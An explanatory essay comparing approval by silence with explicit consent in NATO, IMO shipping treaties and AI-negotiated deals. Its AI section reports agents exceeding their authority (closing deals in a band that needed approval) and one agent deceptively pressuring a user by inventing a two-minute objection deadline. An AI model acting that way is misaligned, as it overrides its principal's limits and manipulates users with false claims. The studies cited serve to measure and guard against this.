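# Approval by Silence and Approval by Explicit Consent: How Objection Windows Work, How Rarely They Are Used, and What Follows for AI-Negotiated Deals

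## What is the difference between approval by silence and approval by an explicit yes?

An organisation that approves proposals needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. It can treat a proposal as approved once a deadline passes without enough objections, or only once the person or body entitled to decide says yes. Governments use both rules, sometimes in the same treaty. Developers of AI agents now face the same choice, because these agents have begun to negotiate purchases, refunds and bills for their users, and somebody has to decide when a deal binds the user.

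In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude trade employees' belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals without going back to the employees for approval. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that when people met to swap the goods, one of them found that his agent had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Suppose the agent had needed to put the deal to him first, in a message on Monday at noon. The message could have read "The snowboard is yours on Wednesday at noon unless you object" or "You get the snowboard only if you approve by Wednesday at noon." Under either rule, he gets the snowboard if he answers yes and doesn't if he answers no. The results differ only if he does nothing, which leaves him with two snowboards under "unless you object" and one under "only if you approve".

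Doing nothing covers a good deal of ground. He may have read the message, liked the deal and seen no need to reply. He may be undecided, or on a plane, or the message may be sitting in a spam folder. From outside these all look alike, so a rule about silence has to treat them alike. (Whether silence deserves to count as consent, morally or in law, is a separate question.)

A proposal that takes effect "unless you object" has an *objection window*, a fixed period after which it counts as approved unless enough of those entitled to object have done so. Approval "only if you approve" is called *affirmative consent*. Diplomats call an objection window a *silence procedure* when the members of a body use it among themselves, usually with a single objection being enough to stop the proposal. A member that objects in time "breaks silence". The same distinction separates consensus from unanimity,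 though people often use the two words interchangeably. The Helsinki Commission (2017), a US government body that follows the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), points out that the OSCE's rules define consensus as "the absence of any objection", whereas unanimity implies an affirmative vote.

### The same treaty under both rules

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, contains both rules in one article, which acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) includes as a schedule. A change to the treaty's articles, or to the first chapter of its annex, needs acceptance by two thirds of the member governments. A change to the rest of the annex counts as accepted when a set period ends, unless more than one third of the governments object, or governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage do.

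Apart from the tonnage test, those two thresholds give the same result when every government replies. With 150 member governments, a change needs 100 acceptances under affirmative consent, and it fails at 51 objections under the objection window. If all 150 reply, a change with 100 in favour and 50 against passes under both rules, and one with 99 in favour and 51 against fails under both. But if 40 accept, 10 object and 100 don't reply, the change passes easily under the objection window and falls 60 acceptances short under affirmative consent, entirely because the two rules treat the 100 silent governments differently.

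States know this and fight over which procedure applies. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was due to vote on a Net-Zero Framework that included a price on ships' carbon emissions. According to BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, many member states supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance by governments, while others insisted on keeping the IMO's usual tacit procedure. Lloyd's List reported in *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* that the United States, Saudi Arabia and other opponents were behind the push, and that the change would make the framework easier to block. Supporters of the framework replied that tacit acceptance had been used for more than 50 years. The US argued in a formal submission that the tacit procedure was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", as quoted in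 Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission*.

The dispute makes most sense if both sides expected many governments to stay silent. It also raises an argument that has some force on its own, which is that the bigger the decision, the less comfortable it is to treat silence as approval. States have not yet adopted the framework. Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the committee session that closed on 4 December 2026 produced only an outline for a new legal text.

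### The parts that vary

The rule "approved unless someone objects" leaves most design choices undecided. Whoever sets up an objection window must decide who has to be told about the proposal, who may object and on what grounds, how many people must object, how long they have, and what happens if someone objects or no one does.

Notice matters more under approval by silence than under explicit consent, because a person who never hears of a proposal approves it by default. When the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall, the UN's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) required the General Assembly's president to write to every member state, give the exact deadline for objections, and attach the draft along with any available information on its cost.

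Rules differ on who may object and on what grounds. Any member state could object in the General Assembly. Only the European Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, can object to an EU delegated act (a rule by which the European Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law). The companies and citizens subject to the rule cannot. A government that objects to a SOLAS change only has to notify the IMO in writing and need not give reasons. A person whose AI agent has struck a deal might likewise be able to refuse it without giving a reason, or only if the agent went outside its instructions.

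The *blocking threshold* is the number of objectors, or the size of the majority, needed to block a proposal. In NATO, a single written objection before the chair's deadline is enough, according to Michel (2024), a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The US Congressional Review Act sets a much higher threshold. To overturn a federal agency's rule, both chambers of Congress must pass a resolution of disapproval, and then either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

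Objection windows last from days to years. The General Assembly's lasted at least 72 hours. Under SOLAS the standard period is two years, and governments can shorten it to no less than one. The right length depends on what an objector has to do before the deadline. A ministry needs months to consult its shipowners, while someone who only has to remember whether he owns a snowboard can reply within a minute if he sees the message.

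The *default at expiry* is what happens to a proposal if nobody acts by the deadline. In an objection window, the proposal passes. Under affirmative consent, it lapses if there is a deadline and otherwise waits, as a change to the SOLAS articles does until enough governments accept it. Some designers leave this default vague. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build AI agents, recommends that an agent whose user does not respond in time send another notification, "proceed with safe default", or abort. These are three different rules, and the second depends entirely on what the builder thinks is safe.

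An objection does not always end a proposal. In NATO, it normally sends the text back to committee. The General Assembly's president could send the objections to the sponsors for further talks, then put a revised draft through another round of silence. Under SOLAS, if the objecting governments are too few to block a change, it takes effect for all the others, an option that neither NATO nor the General Assembly offers.

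The four procedures that recur in the following sections differ most in the blocking threshold.

| Procedure | Blocking threshold | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| NATO silence procedure | One member government | Passes |
| Tacit acceptance of treaty changes (SOLAS technical annex) | More than one third of governments, or governments with at least half of world merchant tonnage | Passes |
| US Congressional Review Act | A majority in both chambers plus the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto | Rule takes effect or stays in effect |
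| EU delegated acts | A majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority (a weighted majority of governments) in the Council | Enters into force |

In every row of the table, silence lets the measure through, but the effort needed to block it varies. One ambassador with instructions can stop a NATO text, while a US agency rule stands unless both chambers of Congress and usually the president reject it. A count of how often each procedure blocks something therefore means little without the column showing what blocking requires.

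### Two errors

Any approval rule can let a bad proposal through or lose a good one. Objection windows are more prone to the first error, because a proposal passes if nobody looks at it, while affirmative consent is more prone to the second, because a proposal fails if nobody answers.

The *catch rate* is the share of bad proposals that a procedure stops. Suppose a person receives 100 deals, 10 of them bad, and looks at half of them, 5 bad and 45 good. She recognises 4 of the 5 bad ones and is content with all of the good ones. Under an objection window, she stops only those 4 deals, so the catch rate is 40 per cent. Under affirmative consent, the 5 bad deals she never looked at also fail, which raises the catch rate to 90 per cent, but the 45 good deals she never looked at fail as well.

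So affirmative consent has stopped 5 more bad deals and lost 45 more good ones. It is the better rule here only if a bad deal does more than nine times as much harm as a good deal does good. In general, if *p* is the share of deals that are bad, *L* the loss from a bad deal and *G* the gain from a good one, requiring a yes pays when

*L* / *G* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The formula does not include her attention, so if she looked at 90 deals out of 100 instead of 50, the choice of rule would matter less, but the same rule would still be better. That result depends on two doubtful assumptions: that she overlooks good and bad deals equally often, and that she is equally attentive under both rules. Someone who likes a deal has no reason to answer during an objection window but an obvious reason to answer when the deal will otherwise lapse, so the number of good deals lost would probably be well below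 45. Many of those would only be delayed, since a reminder can revive an unanswered request. Undoing a bad deal after the money has moved is often harder.

A catch rate doesn't necessarily reflect a person's judgement. Someone who never opens a message catches no bad deals under an objection window and all of them under affirmative consent. The catch rate also can't be calculated from the number of objections alone. If a person objects to 4 deals out of 100, and all 4 are bad, the catch rate is 100% if those were the only bad deals and 10% if there were 40. Public records usually show the number of objections but almost never the number of bad deals.

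### Deals that an AI agent negotiates

In an AI-negotiated deal, an AI agent settles the terms with another party, human or machine, on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation it represents. A *veto window* is an objection window for the principal. The principal learns the terms after the agent settles them, and the deal takes effect at a set time unless the principal objects.

A veto window resembles a common arrangement in which an agent acts first and the user can undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts an agent's actions into those that need no approval, those where the agent goes ahead but notifies the user, who can undo the action, and those where the agent must wait for explicit approval, such as sending money or deleting data. With notify-and-undo, the action has already happened when the user hears of it, whereas a deal under a veto window doesn't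 take effect until the deadline, so an objection in time prevents it. The drawback is that the other side has to wait to learn whether it has a deal.

Anthropic reports in *Trustworthy agents* that repeated approval prompts cause friction and that users sometimes tune them out. One way to reduce this problem is to require an explicit yes only where it matters. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested negotiating agents whose simulated principals gave them two limits: one at which the agent could accept alone, and a worse one that it must never go below. The agent was meant to ask first about any offer between them. For example, a seller might let an agent accept $100 or more, forbid anything under $80, and want to be consulted on every offer in between.

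Across 17 openly available models, agents made a deal in that band without approval, or released a document that needed approval, in between 2 and 23 per cent of negotiations. The models were small or mid-sized and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these rates may not apply to the strongest systems. Liu tested a check in the surrounding software on one model, and it prevented nearly all of the unauthorised agreements. This favours building the approval rule into the software over relying on the agent to follow it.

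An agent can also misstate which rule applies. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran negotiations in which a simulated user had to explicitly consent to the final deal. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. It had, in effect, replaced the consent requirement with an objection window. Agents put groundless pressure of this sort on users in 2.5 per cent of negotiations, ranging from 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 12.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment still asked the user to approve accepted deals, so the agent could not carry out its threat. Such a threat would matter more in a product where the agent itself controls the deadline.

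## How does NATO's silence procedure work?

NATO's founding treaty of 1949 does not include a silence procedure. It requires "unanimous agreement" to invite a new member but sets almost no other rules for how the allies make decisions. They rely instead on a custom that NATO (2023) describes as consensus, which means that nobody votes and the members keep consulting until they have a decision all of them can accept. The silence procedure is a way to find out whether they have reached one.

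### From draft to deadline

The Secretary General, NATO's International Staff or a member government can make a proposal. Before anyone sets a deadline, officials usually discuss it in committees, between the national delegations in Brussels and in the capitals, to find objections and try out compromises. This can take months. In the 1990s a working group of colonels from 18 countries met for eight months to plan NATO's peace operation in Bosnia, according to Gallis (2003), in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a briefing for the US Congress. The alliance's Military Committee then approved the plan, and the ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, reworked the language before approving it.

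Once there is a text, the ambassadors often need instructions from home before they can say whether their governments accept it. The Secretary General, or the chair of the committee concerned, may then circulate the draft under silence and set a deadline for objections. If no government objects in writing to the International Staff by then, the draft becomes a NATO decision. A single objection normally sends it back to the committee.

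In the meantime, the Secretary General can talk to ambassadors and ministers but cannot overrule a member. Trying to would probably backfire. *NATO Decisionmaking* (Michel, 2006) observes that when a NATO official seems to disregard one ally's objections, others tend to object in sympathy, because they may want the same protection later.

The silence procedure involves no vote, so a government cannot abstain. One that would abstain in another organisation must either object by letter or stay silent. Silence at NATO can therefore reflect anything from enthusiasm to opposition that is almost strong enough to prompt a letter.

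By tradition, NATO does not tell the public who broke silence. Governments, sometimes including the objector, leak the name when it suits them, but the tradition has some force. In late 2001, one ally blocked a proposal to plan for NATO support to humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Michel, who was in charge of NATO policy at the Pentagon at the time, still did not name the ally five years later, writing only that it was not the United States.

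### Turkey, February 2003

The best-documented case of members breaking silence came shortly before the US-led invasion of Iraq. The United States asked NATO to start planning how to defend Turkey, a member that borders Iraq, in case Iraq attacked it during the war. It also wanted allies to replace some American troops in the Balkans. France, Germany and Belgium objected in the North Atlantic Council. According to Gallis, they argued that agreeing would mean accepting that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors, which they considered unproven, and would serve as a pretext for war.

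George Robertson, the Secretary General, then invoked the silence procedure. The three governments had already made their views known, but each now had to decide whether to object formally by signing a letter that would stop planning for the defence of an ally. All three sent the letter in time, and the American request failed.

Turkey next asked for consultations in its own name, under the treaty article that lets a member raise a threat to its security. (Michel's 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI, has Turkey making the first request. Gallis wrote within three months of the events and interviewed officials on both sides of the Atlantic, so his order is probably the right one.)

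The United States then proposed taking Turkey's request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. The move removed one objector without overruling it. Germany was willing to help Turkey and dropped its opposition, and Belgium, now alone, gave way as well. The committee approved the planning, and NATO sent radar aircraft, Patriot missiles and other defensive systems to Turkey.

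On paper, Belgium could have blocked the decision alone in either body, but it used its veto alongside two larger countries and gave it up once they were gone. Isolation may not be the only reason. The request now came from the ally that felt threatened, which made it harder to refuse, and the FOI memo calls the change of committee a face-saving compromise for Belgium and Germany.

Some US senators angrily proposed abolishing the consensus rule. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, replied that no member, including the United States, would let the alliance decide on defence commitments without that member's agreement. The Senate settled for a non-binding recommendation that the president seek a discussion of the rule at NATO. Changing the rule would itself have required consensus. The workaround used in 2003 is no longer available, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and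 NATO dissolved the Defence Planning Committee a year later.

### Spain, June 2025

The allies also used the silence procedure to prepare their 2025 commitment to raise defence spending. On 18 June, a week before a summit in The Hague, Secretary General Mark Rutte sent the 32 capitals a draft declaration that would commit every ally to spending 5 per cent of its GDP on defence by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for strictly military purposes and 1.5 per cent for related ones. LaPresse (2025), citing the Spanish newspaper El País, reported that the text would have become final if no country had objected.

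Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, objected. In a letter to Rutte, he called the target unreasonable and counterproductive for Spain. His government added that it did not intend to veto a 5 per cent goal for the other allies. It wanted a text that did not bind Spain, and the draft had to be renegotiated.

The new version circulated on Sunday 22 June. Diplomatic sources cited in Atalayar's *Saving President Sánchez from NATO's 5% target* said it would count as accepted unless comments arrived by 11:30 that morning. El Cronista also describes a deadline after which silence meant approval, but it dates the deal to Saturday night, which is hard to reconcile with letters dated Sunday. It adds that the text no longer expressed a universal commitment and referred to allies without specifying which. The pledge in NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) uses the words "Allies commit to invest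 5% of GDP".

Spain put its position in writing instead of leaving it to silence. The Government of Spain (2025) accepted the draft in a letter, on the understanding that it was committing to deliver the military capabilities NATO had requested "regardless of the share of GDP" this took. Rutte wrote to Sánchez that Spain would have "flexibility" to "determine its own sovereign path", as Fortune (2025) reported. Within a day, NATO and Spain disagreed about what Spain had won. NATO diplomats denied that it had an exemption, according to AFP's *Spain publishes NATO letter to back spending exemption claim* (2025), and Rutte denied that allies could spend whatever they liked as long as they met their capability targets. In La Moncloa's *Declaración institucional del Presidente del Gobierno sobre el acuerdo con la OTAN* (2025), Sánchez told Spaniards that Spain remained within NATO's consensus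 and had managed to change it.

Diplomats said all 32 members had approved the statement's wording that Sunday, according to *NATO countries approve Hague summit statement with 5% defence spending goal* (Gray, Siebold and Bayer, 2025). The statement would become official only when the leaders endorsed it at the summit, which they did on Wednesday, 25 June.

So one government, acting alone, stopped a text that the United States badly wanted and got it rewritten within four days. *NATO is safe, but for how long?* (Draeger and Simonet, 2025) recounts that, in response, President Trump called Spain's conduct terrible and threatened to make the country pay twice as much on trade. Atalayar, in an article openly hostile to Sánchez, reports that Spanish officials tried to recruit other governments but found none.

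Slovakia had also said that it would not meet the target, and Belgium's prime minister was sceptical. Belgium's foreign minister said his country had sought flexibility quietly, without "a noisy statement like Spain" (Vohra, 2025, *NATO members step up spending, but doubts about US remain*). Belgium could interpret the looser wording in its own favour without having had to break silence to get it.

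### The same device at the UN and the OSCE

The UN General Assembly normally votes when its members disagree. During the pandemic, it temporarily used a silence procedure so that it could work remotely. As a side effect, any one of its 193 members could block a draft by objecting.

That mattered in June 2020, when Britain broke silence on the draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. The six objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of the Chinese leadership. In an ordinary session, the phrase's supporters could have asked for a vote and would have had a good chance of winning it. Under the silence procedure, the wording had to change. The declaration that world leaders adopted in September refers to "the common future of present and coming generations", which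 no longer resembles the slogan. Because the six objected together, they were also harder to isolate than Spain would be five years later.

The OSCE, whose members also decide by consensus, has written down much of what NATO leaves to custom. The chair must propose the silence procedure during a meeting and say exactly when it will end, and any state represented there can refuse to use it. A state breaks silence by sending the chair a written objection or amendment. States can also let a decision through and attach an interpretative statement or a formal reservation. At NATO, Spain had to improvise something similar with an exchange of letters.

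### Cover or pressure?

On one reading, the silence procedure spares governments from saying yes in public while leaving every veto in place. The standard example is NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia during the Kosovo conflict. Polls showed that about 95 per cent of Greeks opposed the intervention. The Greek government did not break silence on the council's main decisions to use force, but it kept its own forces out of combat. Michel thinks that if ambassadors had been required to vote by raising their hands, the Greek government probably could not have resisted domestic pressure to vote no, and one or two other reluctant allies might then have followed.

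If that is right, the same 19 governments with the same opinions would have approved the campaign under an objection window and rejected it under affirmative consent. The claim can't be tested, and Michel admires the consensus rule, but the mechanism is plausible. A recorded yes would have given the government's opponents much more to hold against it than not sending a letter of objection did.

*To Protect the Pledge* (Dial, 2022) also stresses the chance to save face, and adds that the procedure leaves room for side deals. A government with doubts can trade its silence for a concession elsewhere, and both parties can deny the trade. A member's silence may therefore reflect a concession rather than support or neglect.

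The less comfortable reading is that the procedure pressures reluctant members through their fear of isolation. Gallis describes both effects. A government that sends no letter can avoid confronting its allies around the table and avoid news reports that it is out of step. He says the procedure works best when only one government would have to object, since that government may hold back to avoid standing alone. That fits what Belgium did in 2003, and it may fit Greece, which Gallis says chose not to object "knowing its allies wished to take military action against Serbia".

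The two readings are compatible because they concern different audiences. Voters at home don't see their government vote yes, while allies can usually work out who sent the letter of objection. Dial calls objections under the procedure anonymous, but they can only be anonymous to the public, because the objector has to identify itself in writing to the Secretary General or his staff. A government in Greece's position would face criticism at home for voting yes and abroad for objecting, so both audiences give it a reason to stay silent.

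Changing NATO's rule would separate the effects of political cover at home and pressure from allies. A public vote would remove the cover but leave the pressure, and a secret ballot would do the reverse. If secret ballots produced many more refusals, this would suggest that fear of isolation had been discouraging objections. NATO has never tried a secret ballot, so the evidence consists of a few episodes and the judgement of people who were close to them.

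Those episodes at least show that the pressure has limits. In 2001 the unnamed ally blocked a proposal alone, and in 2025 Spain broke silence against the wishes of an American president known to retaliate. Governments seem to accept isolation when the matter is important enough, but these cases don't show how many lesser objections they keep to themselves.

### How often do allies break silence?

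NATO publishes no count of broken silences, so its objection rate is unknown. It makes thousands of decisions a year, all tied in some way to consensus, but there is also no public figure for how many go through a silence procedure. When Gallis looked for research on the subject in 2003, he found "virtually no literature" and had to rely on interviews.

The known cases don't show how often governments object. They are known because somebody leaked or published them, which happens when a dispute is bitter or politically useful. If a government holds up a committee paper over the wording of one paragraph, outsiders are unlikely to hear of it. Such cases could be rare or happen every week.

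Even a complete list would miss the objections that officials deal with in earlier rounds of consultation, where most of the deciding takes place, according to the FOI memo. The totals would also depend on whether one counted first attempts or final outcomes. Turkey's air defences in 2003 and the allies' 5 per cent declaration in 2025 were both refused at first and later approved, so they could be counted as two refusals or two approvals.

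## How can a treaty change bind a state that never answered?

One ally can stop a NATO text with a single letter, and the 32 allies have usually discussed the text for weeks beforehand. But in a treaty with more than 100 parties, some follow every negotiation and others barely take part, so a change that needs formal acceptance from most of them can take decades. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had this problem in the 1960s and solved it by treating silence as acceptance.

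### Why explicit acceptance was slow

Governments had good reasons for wanting explicit consent. IMO's *Conventions*, the organisation's guide to its treaties, traces ratification to a time when messages travelled slowly. A government could read what its envoy had signed before confirming the treaty, to make sure that he had not exceeded his powers. The wait also gave it time to pass any laws the treaty required.

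Early shipping treaties applied the same idea to amendments, which took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted them. As more states joined, that share became harder to reach. For example, a treaty that took effect with 15 acceptances would need 72 to amend it once it had 108 parties.

Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that incorporated all six sets, with a tacit acceptance procedure for most technical changes. They had already put similar procedures into the 1972 convention on preventing collisions and the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL.

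Changes to the IMO's founding convention still require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the members, so explicit and tacit acceptance can be compared within one organisation. i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention* records that a 1991 change adding the Facilitation Committee to the convention took effect in 2008. A 1993 change took nine years, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and i-law lists a 2021 change as not yet in force.

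| Change | Acceptance | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS 1960, six sets of amendments | Explicit | 1966–1973 | Never | – |
| IMO Convention, Facilitation Committee | Explicit | November 1991 | December 2008 | 17 years |
| IMO Convention, articles 16, 17 and 19 | Explicit | November 1993 | November 2002 | 9 years |
| SOLAS 1974, amendments of May 2004 | Tacit | May 2004 | July 2006 | 25 months |
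| MARPOL, certification of ship engines | Tacit | April 2025 | March 2027 (planned) | 23 months |
| MARPOL, emission control area in the North-East Atlantic | Tacit | Spring 2026 | September 2027 (planned) | 16 months |

The IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the general range under tacit acceptance. The comparison with 17 years somewhat exaggerates the procedure's advantage, because the changes to the founding convention concerned the IMO's internal organisation and few governments can have thought them urgent. The SOLAS record is better evidence because it concerns ship safety both before and after the switch. Changes now take effect sooner because the procedure sets a date instead of waiting for governments to accept, so the shorter times don't show that governments decide faster.

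### From proposal to binding rule

Under the SOLAS text that i-law reproduces, the IMO's Secretary-General must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to the treaty may take part, including any that do not belong to the IMO. Adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present. After adoption, governments normally have two years to object. If too few object to block the amendment, it takes effect six months after that period ends.

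MARPOL works in much the same way, but faster. The treaty, which is included as a schedule to South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, sets an objection window of at least ten months, followed by the same six-month wait. An amendment fails if objections come from at least one third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

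So silence can bind a government only after a two-thirds vote in favour. That vote also makes it hard to block an amendment later. Annex VI of MARPOL, on air pollution, has 108 parties, according to the IMO, so 36 objections would stop a change to it. But when an amendment passes, at most a third of the voters have opposed it. Unless all 108 parties vote and split exactly 72 to 36, fewer than 36 will have voted no. To block the amendment, they need objections from governments that abstained, stayed away or have changed their minds, or the objectors must together hold half of the world's tonnage.

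Under explicit acceptance, the same amendment needs 72 acceptances, from parties with at least half of the tonnage, so 37 governments that never write back are enough to stop it. And if it does take effect, it binds only those that have accepted it. (The IMO's founding convention has yet another rule. Once two thirds of the members have accepted a change, it takes effect for all of them, including any that never answered.)

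### Opting out and blocking

An objection to a treaty change can exempt the objecting government from the change, and can also help stop it for everyone.

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, offer only the exemption. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), regulations bind all members except those that reject them, or enter reservations, in time. In June 2024 the WHO's members adopted amendments that included a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

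The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. It had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but the State Department pointed out that the amendments would still have bound it if it had said nothing. Italy also rejected them. The amendments took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025, and they would have taken effect for the countries that wanted them however many others had rejected them.

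Fisheries bodies often let a member exempt itself from a measure by objecting, and release all members if enough of them object. Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission have 120 days to object to a conservation measure, and the measure does not bind a member that objects. If more than a third of the members object, it does not bind the others either, although they may still follow it.

This happened to a measure the commission adopted by vote in February 2023. It would have restricted drifting fish-aggregating devices, the rafts that tuna fleets set adrift to attract fish, and banned their use for 72 days a year. More than a third of the members objected, including the European Union, whose fleet relies heavily on the devices, so the measure did not become binding on anyone. The commission adopted a new set of limits in 2024, without the seasonal ban. The original measure had needed two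 thirds of the votes cast, so some of the objectors must have abstained, missed the vote or changed their minds.

SOLAS and MARPOL also combine the two effects, but a government that opts out may gain little. Ships carry certificates to show that they meet the treaty's standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. Under SOLAS, governments that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objector's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. MARPOL treats an objector as a non-party for that amendment, and its parties apply a principle of "no more favourable treatment" so that ships from outside the treaty gain no advantage in their ports. A tanker whose government has objected may therefore still have to meet the new standard to unload in a country that accepted it.

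SOLAS also lets governments that need more time exempt themselves from an amendment for up to a year, or longer if the committee agrees, and other parties must keep recognising their certificates. Under MARPOL, a party can declare, before an annex amendment takes effect, that the amendment will bind it only if it expressly approves. MarineLink reports that the United States made such a declaration in February 2002 over a revised rule for oil tankers, citing technical differences from its own Oil Pollution Act.

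### The dispute over the net-zero rules

A government can exempt its own ships from a rule more easily than it can shield them from that rule in foreign ports. A government that strongly opposes a shipping rule therefore has a reason to stop it altogether, and the price on carbon emissions in the IMO's Net-Zero Framework had strong opponents.

The framework is an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 (gCaptain, *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*) and planned to adopt it that October. It would then take effect in 2027, after the usual 16 months.

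Those April figures help to explain the fight that followed. On a vote to adopt, 63 to 16 would have been well over two thirds. The 16 opponents would then have been 20 short of the 36 objections needed to block the framework by numbers. But under explicit acceptance, even if every government that voted yes in April had accepted in writing, the framework would have been at least nine short of the 72 acceptances it needed. A large group of states had abstained, and if they had also taken no action after adoption, the framework would have gone through under the objection procedure but failed under explicit acceptance.

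The US push for explicit acceptance that October came late, but MARPOL allows the committee to require it. An amendment to an annex is accepted tacitly unless the committee decides otherwise when it adopts the text. Lloyd's List reported that the US called explicit acceptance a "simple way to forestall" concerns about the framework and accused its supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Brazil replied that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

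Explicit acceptance would also have left it uncertain when the rules would start, and some requirements might have applied from dates that had already passed. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the drafters had assumed tacit acceptance when they wrote fixed dates into the text, with the first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028.

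Accounts differ on whether most delegations supported tacit acceptance. In *Guiding principles for developing mid-term GHG reduction measures* (2026), a paper submitted to an IMO working group, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates say that tacit acceptance was "unacceptable to the majority of delegations", which were ready to support the American proposal. Lloyd's List reported during the meeting that most countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and that the committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said so as well. The Lloyd's List report is more credible because the chair's assessment supports it and the later paper comes from two opponents of the framework. But the report covers one day's debate. It also said that China, which had backed the framework the day before, appeared to favour explicit acceptance, and that the framework might be in trouble if the question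 went to a vote.

LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports in its *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) that the drafting group produced a text with both procedures as options. Before the committee could review that text, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, after what gCaptain describes as American threats of tariffs and sanctions against states that supported the framework. The IMO will not formally release a record of the discussions until the session resumes and concludes, so there are no official minutes to show which side had the majority in those discussions.

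The delay has since grown. In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group and tentatively scheduled the adjourned session to resume on 4 December, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). But when the committee's regular meeting opened on 30 November, the IMO extended it to include 4 December. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) points out that this ruled out adoption, because the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the adjourned session, not the regular one.

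The regular meeting instead produced an outline under which the rules would take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period would start in January 2030. Gao reports that negotiators will work on a new text based on this outline in April rather than return to the 2025 framework. The outline is weaker in several respects. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it replaces the two tiers of emission targets with a single tier, at least at first, and would let companies meet their obligations by investing in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into a fund.

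The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance therefore remains open. A 2029 starting date makes most sense if negotiators expect tacit acceptance, because nobody can guarantee when 72 governments will have replied. Opponents have delayed the framework for over a year. They have lodged no formal objections under the treaty, because the objection window opens only after adoption.

### Did the states agree in advance?

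Part of the case for tacit acceptance is that it is faster and gives more certainty. A shipowner ordering a vessel that will sail for decades wants to know which rules will apply and when. In October 2025 the World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that explicit acceptance of the net-zero rules could bring uncertainty lasting "years or decades", Lloyd's List reported. Tacit acceptance also prevents governments with no view on an amendment from blocking it by accident, while those that object can still say so in a short letter.

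However, a state can acquire new legal duties without anyone at home having decided to accept them. A small ministry may not be able to review every amendment within ten months, let alone prepare a law to implement it. If the state discovers a problem after the amendment has taken effect, it can no longer object and must seek a further amendment or leave the treaty. Amendments may also take effect more slowly in practice than in law, because the IMO has no power to enforce its conventions and relies on governments to do so, and a government that never noticed an amendment is unlikely to be enforcing it.

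Defenders reply that every party accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty, knowing that technical rules would change without its express approval and keeping the right to object. Some states have adapted their domestic law to the procedure. In the United States, *33 U.S.C. § 1909* generally requires the Senate's consent before the president accepts a MARPOL amendment, but leaves certain amendments to the annexes to the secretary of state. Congress thus decided how to handle that whole class of amendments once, in advance.

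This reply is convincing for ordinary amendments, such as those on the certification of engines. States that joined MARPOL wanted rules that would keep up with technology, and a party that dislikes a rule has several ways to avoid being bound by it. The reply is less convincing where opting out does little good because foreign ports will apply the rule anyway. It also depends on how much the original consent covered. A government that agreed decades ago to have its silence count as acceptance of technical standards did not obviously agree to the same for everything a later majority might put in an annex.

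Under MARPOL, an amendment to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex, and a new annex needs explicit acceptance. Several governments doubted that Annex VI could include a fund financed by charges on ships. BIMCO reports that the IMO's legal division advised that it could if the parties so decided. But Ship & Bunker reported that several delegations were still arguing in November 2026 that mandatory contributions fall outside the annex. If they are right, the argument from prior consent doesn't apply to the carbon price.

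If they are wrong, the argument still does not show that the committee had to use tacit acceptance. By joining MARPOL, states also accepted the clause that lets the committee require explicit acceptance for a particular amendment, so the American request and the refusal by the framework's supporters were both within the agreed procedure. Prior consent can explain why a silent state is bound once the committee has chosen tacit acceptance, but the committee still needs another reason to choose it, such as the urgency of the rule or the harm delay would cause.

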